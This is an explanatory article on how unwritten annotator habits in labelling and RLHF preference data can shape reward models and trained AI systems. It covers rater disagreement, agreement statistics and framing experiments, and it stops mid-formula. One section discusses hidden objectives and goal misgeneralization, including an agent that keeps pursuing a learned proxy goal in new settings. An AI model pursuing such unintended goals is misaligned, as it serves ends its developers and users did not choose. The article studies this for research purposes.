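# How undocumented annotation conventions become hidden objectives in trained AI systems

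## What is an undocumented annotation convention?

Many AI systems learn from people's judgments about data, such as which objects appear in a photograph, which of two chatbot answers is better, or how many points an essay deserves. The people who supply these judgments are called annotators. They work from instructions, but no instructions cover every case. When the instructions don't cover a case, the annotator still has to answer, and that answer goes into the training data with the others.

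Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give a small example from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. In an experiment, raters (annotators who compare or score a model's outputs) ranked possible replies to messages about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is of no use to people in other countries. Mu and colleagues cite this as a case of underspecified instructions, which can lead annotators to rely on "personal biases", and as a reason to score replies against written rules instead.

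Those raters followed an annotation convention, which is a regular way of settling cases that the task definition leaves open. Their task was to rank replies, and the definition did not specify which country's hotline a good reply should name. A convention is undocumented when it is missing from the documents available to the people who train, audit or use the model. Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a convention shifts the data in the same direction every time the same kind of case comes up.

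A convention is also different from a mistake. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They call it error when an annotator does not follow the instructions, ambiguity when the instructions lack the information needed to determine the answer, and impossibility when the item itself lacks that information. The hotline rankings look like ambiguity, probably with some impossibility, since a message about self-harm may not reveal where its writer lives. The instructions therefore need work, and retraining careless raters would not help much.

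Developers sometimes leave the gap on purpose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its early data collection, in which the company largely let crowdworkers use their intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" mean. To see how much room this leaves, Buyl and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge response pairs from that dataset and a second public one against 21 principles for chatbots. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured opposite responses, so a rater had to decide which principle to follow. In other pairs, no principle favoured either response, so the rater's choice rested on something outside the list.

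### From a judgment to a behaviour

Comparisons like these shape a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect preference data, records of which of two or more outputs a rater judged better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any output. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The model in this last step is usually called the policy, because it is a rule for producing outputs.

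RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF handles the rest, mainly style and preferences that are hard to put into words, which is where an unwritten convention can most influence the model.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

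P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The developers know which output won in each pair, and they adjust the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

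Suppose raters see many pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include the US hotline number, and they choose the reply with the number 73 per cent of the time. The best fit is a bonus of one point for including the number. The raters' reasons don't affect the calculation, because each record contains only a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cautions that such records are "judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure, and possible ambiguity". The records include none of those circumstances.

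The training data can also omit the rater's doubts. Lambert describes early projects in which raters marked their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so a rater who found the replies equally good still had to favor one. The developers then reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference, perhaps based on a familiar phone number, carried the same weight as a strong one.

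In the last step, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the US number raises a reply's score, replies containing it can become more common for users everywhere, including in conversations unlike any that a rater saw. But the policy may not learn the convention, either because the reward model fails to pick it up or because the penalty and other sources of reward outweigh it.

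Systems that learn directly from labels need no reward model. A program that finds vehicles in video, for example, learns to reproduce the annotator's labels.

### Five ways a convention stays undocumented

Harvey and colleagues found that published studies leave out many of the decisions that shape annotations, and that annotation teams often treat these decisions as defaults. The reason a decision goes unrecorded affects how easily anyone could find the convention later.

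The simplest case is an individual habit. Some researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues described annotators who judged a text's sentiment from keywords instead of reading it closely. Such an annotator might mark "not bad at all" as negative. Annotators who read the whole phrase would label it differently, so comparing annotators' labels has a fair chance of exposing the habit.

A habit that annotators share is harder to catch because it doesn't make them disagree. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (2024), a manual for marking names in text, contains an example. An early version did not include language names among the things to mark. Annotators marked them anyway, probably because the same word often names both a language and its speakers, and the guidelines did include names of speakers. The organisers accepted the practice and wrote it into the next version. They might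 have missed it if they had looked only at inter-annotator agreement (how often annotators give the same answer). Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can agree while all applying the same flawed assumption.

Conventions can also come from spoken instructions. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) draws on fieldwork at two annotation centres, including regular debriefs at which staff passed on clients' new instructions and changed priorities. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of annotation firms in Argentina and Bulgaria, describes how the founder of the firm in Sofia explained a client's instructions in English while a colleague translated them into Arabic for annotators who needed it. When labels diverged, the firm called people in for what the founder termed "alignment meetings". Unless somebody takes notes, a rule settled at such a meeting is recorded only in the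 labels. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that managers announce every change to the guidelines in writing, so that all annotators get the same information at the same time.

A convention may also be written down but kept private. The Sofia firm's client sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions for outlining and grading damage to cars, and it asked the researchers not to publish the details of its labels, which it regarded as a strategic advantage. Tesla's instructions to the people who label its driving video are also private. According to *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, firms that supply annotators may keep their own detailed notes for training newcomers, alongside the client's guidelines. An auditor who obtained only the client's guidelines would not see those notes.

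The last source is a choice built into the label categories or the interface. Another client of the Sofia firm had annotators label every face in a face-recognition project with one of two sexes and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The firm's annotators were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, a region that none of the seven labels names. The list was in writing, but the client's short email did not explain how to label people the list left out. The annotators had to choose a label for them anyway, and they told the researchers that the work was easy.

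The unit of annotation is a less visible choice of this kind. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and the team enlarged the unit of text so that coders would agree more often. A remark that a lawyer repeated three times in one exchange was then counted only once. The interviewee was unhappy about this because repetition affects listeners.

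By contrast, the *Annotation Style Guide for the Blinker Project* shows a team documenting its conventions as it made them. Annotators at the University of Pennsylvania were linking words that translate one another in English and French Bible verses. Nine of them tested a draft of the guidelines, and four returned to discuss each type of disagreement briefly and vote on it. The coordinator compiled the votes and the examples behind them into detailed guidelines, and settled later difficulties by email ballot. A vote can be as arbitrary as a habit, but anyone who uses the Blinker data can look up what the annotators decided.

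### Two senses of "hidden objective"

Writers on AI use "objective" both for what training rewards and for what a trained model is trying to do. In the first, weaker sense, a hidden objective is a behaviour that training rewarded though no one specified it. If RLHF makes a model give the US hotline number more often because some raters liked it, the model has a hidden objective in this sense, whether or not it is trying to give that number.

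The strong sense requires a goal that the model represents and acts on across situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a fitting definition, in which a policy plans towards "internally-represented goals" if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A chatbot with the hotline number as a goal in this sense would find new ways to show the user the number when the usual way was unavailable, unlike a chatbot that had merely picked up a stock phrase.

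Behaviour alone often fails to distinguish the two. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) note in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that people say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm without supposing that anything inside it corresponds to the intention. They therefore require a goal to be present before the action begins (pre-commitment), to be able to lead to different means in different surroundings (plasticity), and to last while the action is under way (persistence).

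The researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes code, and traced the signal for its next sub-task to 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three tokens before the model began to write the relevant code, a description read out from those heads matched at least part of the coming step about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers copied the signal into a program in a different language, it triggered the same operation in up to 96 per cent of cases. Researchers can therefore test for the strong sense. However, the prompt spelled out the sub-tasks in this experiment, and it would not spell out a convention absorbed from preference data.

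### Three claims that need separate evidence

To argue that an undocumented convention has become a hidden objective is to make three claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

One claim is that the convention existed, meaning that annotators settled the open cases in a regular way. Researchers can establish this from instructions, interviews and the labels. The hotline example meets this standard, based on the account of the people who ran the experiment.

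Another claim is that the convention changed the model. A chatbot might give out US phone numbers because Americans wrote much of the text it first learned from, and it might have done the same with different raters. The cleanest test is to train two models on data that differ only in the convention. Buyl and colleagues' results show why this claim needs checking. On Anthropic's dataset, human raters went against the principles in 28.9 per cent of the cases where the principles agreed. Two reward models trained on the same data did so in about 22 and 23 per cent. Yet RLHF with such reward models barely changed the policies: Mistral-7B's rate went from 8.0 to 9.1 per cent and Llama-3 8B's from 66.1 to 67.3, both within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human discretion on to the final model. Their measure is indirect, since they asked each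 policy to choose between two given replies, and a model can change what it writes without changing how it judges. Still, the results show that a chatbot won't necessarily pick up a pattern from its raters, even if a reward model has.

The remaining claim, that the model pursues the convention as a goal, is the hardest to support. Some of the evidence has to come from situations unlike those in training, where a goal and a stock response would lead to different behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that did well in training and then, in new situations, competently pursued something their designers did not want. The competence matters because a system that simply fails in a new setting gives no sign of a goal. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent trained in a game where keys were scarce and opening boxes with them earned reward. The agent learned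 to collect keys, and once keys were plentiful it went on skilfully collecting them, though most had no box left to open.

Even good behavioural tests leave room for dispute. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and that behavioural tests need to be combined with an examination of the model's internal representations. The researchers studied a language model navigating a grid, and could decode from its internal activity a rough map that included the location of the goal. They knew what to look for because they had chosen the goal, whereas someone investigating an undocumented convention first has to guess what the goal might be.

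## How much can a small labelling choice change a trained model?

The surest way to measure the effect of a labelling choice is to have people label the same items under two sets of instructions and train a model on each set of labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, did this with four invented rulebooks: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

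For every photo or comment, 20 people recruited online said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person found at least one banned feature. Another 20 people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. People who saw the rule found fewer violations in all four settings, even though the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave close calls the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone in a way that an inaccurate description would not.

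The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and compared their output with the judgments of people who had seen the rule. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms, although the results for comments were noisy. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it does when 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels are corrupted. Both datasets record violations, and someone who sees only the labels cannot tell which question the annotators answered.

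Changing the layout of a task can matter too, even though a designer might not think of it as a labelling decision. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), researchers randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task in which they labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They then trained a separate model on each version's labels and found that the task's design affected the models' performance and predictions. In a dissertation on annotation, Beck found that people labelled hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two.

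### Patterns copied from the examples

Instructions usually include a few worked examples, and annotators may copy features of them that nobody intended as rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written most of the questions. For each benchmark, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and searched for it in the collected data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73 per cent of the examples and about 60 per cent of the data. In Quoref, which tests whether a system can tell what a word in a passage refers to, questions asking for a name with wording like "What is the name" made up 36 per cent of the instructions' examples and nearly 60 per cent of the questions that crowdworkers wrote.

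To check whether the task itself calls for such questions, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without the examples. With examples, 68 per cent of their questions about the duration of events used "how long", compared with 38 per cent without. For Quoref, 32 per cent used "What is the name" with examples and 8 per cent without. The differences are large, though only ten people took part.

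The effect on models depended heavily on how much of the training data followed the pattern. Drop is a benchmark of questions that require arithmetic on facts in a passage. A model trained only on Drop questions with the dominant pattern, such as "How many yards", scored 75.7 out of 100 on new questions of that kind and 31.8 on the rest. This is probably partly because "how many" questions always have a number as their answer, so the model never practised answering with a name. When the researchers trained it on the full dataset, its score on the rest rose to 78.9, slightly above its score on questions with the pattern.

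Across seven benchmarks, models trained on the full data still did somewhat better on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller version of T5, a language model from Google, averaged 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on those without it (one benchmark, Drop, needed a different model). The gap was narrower for a larger T5, but for BART, another language model, it was about 10 per cent at both sizes. Because the same crowdworkers wrote the test questions, the pattern also raises the benchmark scores. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be today.

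### Models that recognise annotators

A model can also learn the habits of one person, especially if that person wrote much of the dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets written by crowdworkers: OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). They trained BERT, a language model then close to the state of the art, with and without a tag identifying the writer of each item. The tag raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance.

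A model may infer who wrote an item from its wording, even without a tag. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise items by each dataset's five most productive writers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for those in CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the person who had written 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. On MNLI, its scores were below 0.5.

The researchers then tested models on examples by writers whose work was absent from the training data. They held out five groups of less productive writers from each dataset and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half the cases.

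Some writers may produce harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran a further test on the writers who had produced the most. They moved 10 to 30 per cent of a held-out writer's items into the training data, replacing an equal number of other items. If the questions were merely hard, seeing a few of them should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers in both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but barely changed on MNLI, which has over 400,000 items spread more evenly among its writers. The models had learned something specific to the writers in the two smaller datasets, though this may have been their phrasing or favourite topics rather than how they settled open cases.

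### When the score changes but the model does not

Annotators also help build the tests developers use to judge models. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Crowdworkers saw a grid of 48 photos and a category, such as "throne", and selected the photos that belonged to it. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, so a photo that seven out of ten workers select as a throne has a selection frequency of 0.7.

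Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool, each with ten photos per category, and removed any wrong labels by hand. They then ran existing classifiers on each set.

| How the researchers chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the original photos | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
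| From photos with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The photos with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point spread is about as wide as the spread among nearly all the neural networks Recht and colleagues tested. The drop in the first row was puzzling because those photos should have been as easy as the originals. The researchers suspected that small variations in how people had annotated the photos caused the drop.

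Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical error instead. About ten workers had judged each photo, so every selection frequency was a rough estimate. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged ones that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins look identical to the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time when you flip them again. Similarly, the pool of new photos probably contained more doubtful images than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered it. Some doubtful photos scored high by chance and entered the new test as matches for clear ones.

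A simplified model shows how much this could matter. If n workers judge each photo, the new test set is a mixture:

share that matches ImageNet = n / (n + α + β)

The rest of the set resembles the unfiltered pool, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary within that pool. Engstrom and colleagues use α = β = 2 as an illustration. With those values and ten workers per photo, 71 per cent of the set would be as intended and 29 per cent would resemble the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share would still be 9 per cent.

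When the researchers collected 40 new judgments per photo, the original images had an average selection frequency of 85 per cent and the new ones 81 per cent. Correcting for the error reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Different annotation criteria may explain some of the remaining drop. Workers in the later study may have judged photos a little differently from those who built ImageNet, and only the original photos had passed both groups' standards. Engstrom and colleagues could not test this without knowing more about both rounds of labelling.

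Neither team retrained the classifiers for these comparisons. The results therefore concern measured accuracy, not learned behaviour.

### Experiments since 2025

More recent work has varied the question that preference raters answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple driving game in which each move subtracts a point, each coin adds a point and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", which leaves the standard of comparison open. A second group chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", and a third chose the one that reflected "better decision-making".

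Judging by outcomes can conflict with judging by decisions. A lottery winner has a good outcome, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Both standards fit the Bradley–Terry formula, but with different scores. For outcomes, the score is the number of points collected along the path. For decisions, it is the number of points lost compared with the best possible play, with a minus sign. An algorithm that assumes one standard when raters used the other can learn the wrong reward.

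Each group had only nine people. The question about outcomes shifted answers significantly towards the intended standard, while the question about decisions produced a smaller shift that could be due to chance. When the algorithm assumed the matching standard, reward functions learned from either question led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the neutral question. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question written to encourage one standard significantly shifted answers towards another, so a developer who chooses a question carefully may still create a convention by accident.

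In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then converted the same ratings into different formats to train seven language models. Training on the full five-point scale reduced toxic output about 22 per cent more than training on a simple agree or disagree. Keeping every rating, including those that conflicted, reduced it about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote. Some of this may reflect the amount of data, since the two-way format dropped neutral answers and each majority vote replaced about three ratings. Still, Ali and colleagues found changes in what the models wrote, whereas Buyl and colleagues had found that RLHF barely changed which replies a model favoured. Part of this contrast may be because Ali and colleagues trained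 their models directly on preferences, without a reward model.

AI annotators are also sensitive to wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested different wordings of a prompt with the same meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, but using synonyms made no significant difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also reports substantial disagreement between labels from prompts with the same meaning.

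More explicit instructions don't always help much. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 64 versions of a prompt, and adding classification rules improved agreement with human labels by only about 3 percentage points. The gain can be far larger when the prompt happens to state the convention the original annotators followed. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), a model labelling Reuters news articles scored 60.6 when the prompt asked whether an article "expressed" a topic, and 80.5 when it asked for the main topic. On a measure that weights rare and common topics equally, the score rose by less than two points, and a similar change lowered the scores for EU legal documents.

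Replacing the annotator can matter less than changing the question the annotator is asked. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes preference data built from the judgments of AI models. When the researchers substituted other AI judges and kept the rest of the procedure the same, 91.7 per cent of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2 per cent reversed. The judges could still be wrong, because AI annotators can share a definition that differs from the one their users have in mind.

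### What an experiment can rule out

Suppose a content filter flags more comments than human moderators do. Its training comments may have been unusually rude, its annotators may have been unusually strict, or they may have answered a different question from the one the moderators answer. The filter's output would look much the same in each case.

Balagopalan and colleagues could separate these explanations because they controlled the labelling. Both groups judged the same items, so the choice of comments could not explain the gap. The researchers also told a third group what the feature labels were for, to check whether the extra context of seeing the rule made people stricter or more lenient, but the gap remained. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference either. The request for a verdict is therefore the most likely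 cause.

By controlling whose work entered the training data, Geva and colleagues showed that training a model on a particular writer's work improved its performance on that writer's questions. They could not, however, assign writing habits to people.

An equivalent test of a released chatbot would require a second version trained without the suspected convention, which outsiders can rarely obtain. The classifiers that found too many violations had a hidden objective in the weak sense, but Balagopalan and colleagues did not test whether they also had one in the strong sense.

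## What does disagreement among raters reveal?

Outsiders who cannot retrain a chatbot can sometimes compare different people's ratings of the same replies. If two raters have different ways of deciding cases that the guidelines leave open, their ratings of those cases will differ.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports how often raters agreed with one another when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors but not given the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time.

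For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" themselves. Its researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They chose workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, and at one stage about 20 people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time.

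The 63 per cent figure compares Anthropic's crowdworkers with researchers, so it does not show that the crowdworkers disagreed with one another more than OpenAI's raters did. The crowdworkers could have agreed among themselves on nearly everything and still differed from the researchers.

### What agreement can hide

Two people who choose between replies at random will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this:

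κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both replies in a pair are equally likely to win, expected agreement is 0.5. InstructGPT's 72.6 per cent agreement gives a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63 per cent gives 0.26.

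Neither measure can show whether raters share a convention. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of replies. In 60 pairs, one reply is clearly better and both raters choose it. In the other 40, the replies are equally good but one is longer. The software shuffles the order of the replies in each pair, so each rater picks the first reply about half the time.

| How the raters settle the 40 open pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa | How often they choose the longer reply in those pairs |
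|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | about 80% | about 0.6 | about 50% |
| One picks the longer reply, the other the shorter | 60% | 0.2 | 50% |
| Both pick the longer reply | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |

The raters with opposite habits agree least, but their habits cancel out when the developer pools their answers. The raters who share a habit agree perfectly and choose the longer reply every time. High agreement therefore can't rule out a convention, although low agreement can expose one. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the correction depends only on how often each rater picks the first or second reply.

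Anthropic's crowdworkers may have shared a habit of this kind. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. If most of them trusted the links, comparing their answers would have revealed little, and someone would have had to try the links to find the problem.

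Raters can also come to agree by talking. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing text summaries agreed with one another on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest. They agreed about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports a similar rise among 70 full-time crowdworkers who judged the safety of chatbot answers. Their agreement rate rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent over two months of quality control. Early disputes concerned how far an answer's correctness should affect its harmlessness, and how a chatbot should approach topics such as gun control. The workers may have made fewer mistakes by the end, but they may also have learned to settle such questions in the same way. An outside company handled all contact with them, so the researchers may not have known how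 the workers settled these questions.

Some disagreement arises because a single question covers two criteria. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one combined judgment. When they judged the criteria separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. The combined question left each rater to decide how much weight to give safety. With separate questions, the developers make that decision during training, where they can at least record it.

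### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual raters' answers in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The public versions of both had previously contained only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's also left out items with high disagreement. Anyone working from those files would have missed much of the evidence that raters' conventions differed.

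MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each rated by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each rated by three to five. Zhang and colleagues found that raters favoured opposite replies in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, even though they ignored cases in which everyone's preference was slight. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

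The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
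| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and the instructions would have to specify which one a good reply should follow.

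Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75 per cent of the disagreements. But classifying the disagreements required judgment, and when three of the researchers independently sorted 50 more pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A single disputed pair can't establish a convention, because a rater who prefers the short reply about necklaces may prefer a long one about something else.

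Standard reward models reflect these splits only weakly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's average scores, and the gap between its scores for two replies was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.22 when they were divided. When raters on both sides had strong preferences, the gap was 1.34.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses could signal that raters disagreed about them. They measured how often the gap was smaller for a randomly chosen disputed pair than for a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the standard reward models they trained got between 0.44 and 0.49. A chatbot trained with such a reward model can therefore learn to take one side of a dispute almost as firmly as if everyone had agreed.

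### Raters who contradict themselves

To distinguish a habit from a passing whim, researchers need to see how the same person judges similar items. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

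Ghafouri and colleagues called two ratings inconsistent if the same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 36 per cent of the pairs they checked were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is unclear because it is 20 per cent of 683 pairs in the main results but 55 per cent of nearly 44,000 pairs in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold.

Some ratings are hard to explain as considered judgments. One rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

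Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that many recorded responses are not preferences. Some people answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or misread the task. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

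To find those raters, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gave unusually similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, but PluriHarms prompts vary by design in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every prompt about animal cruelty a 90 gets a lower ratio than one who gives the mild prompts 30 and the graphic ones 95, though the second rater may be applying a more careful standard. The ratio may therefore partly measure how uniformly strict a rater is, which could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings.

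The two headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

For the majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 per cent) changed when they drew only consistent raters, and 11 changed when they drew only inconsistent ones. The 18.6 per cent figure appears to combine the two, although only the 17 changes came from filtering out inconsistent raters. They do not report the effect of removing half the raters at random, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

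Their broader argument about preferences rests on limited evidence too. They classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave identical replies different scores, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. They also decided for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange.

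The reworded prompts suggest that some inconsistencies came from differences in wording. On three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. However, the reactor request averaged 79.6 in one wording and 64.7 in the other. Random answers would not produce such a gap, so many raters probably reacted to the wording in the same way, perhaps because the second version asked about maximising power output, which sounds less like sabotage.

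The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some ratings, especially of trivial exchanges, contain little information about what a person wants. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could also strengthen undocumented conventions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own reading consistently and so pass every consistency test. A developer who keeps only consistent raters will keep both and may discard people whose judgments were less settled.

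### Conditions that affect many raters at once

Raters may also change their standards together, for instance if they work under the same stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain could make raters favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no new data. Most of the evidence they cite about strain concerns content moderators, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies.

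They use simple arithmetic to show why hiring more raters might not solve the problem. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater prefers a given reply under normal conditions, f the share of judgments made under strain, and δ the change in that probability caused by strain:

average preference = p₀ + fδ

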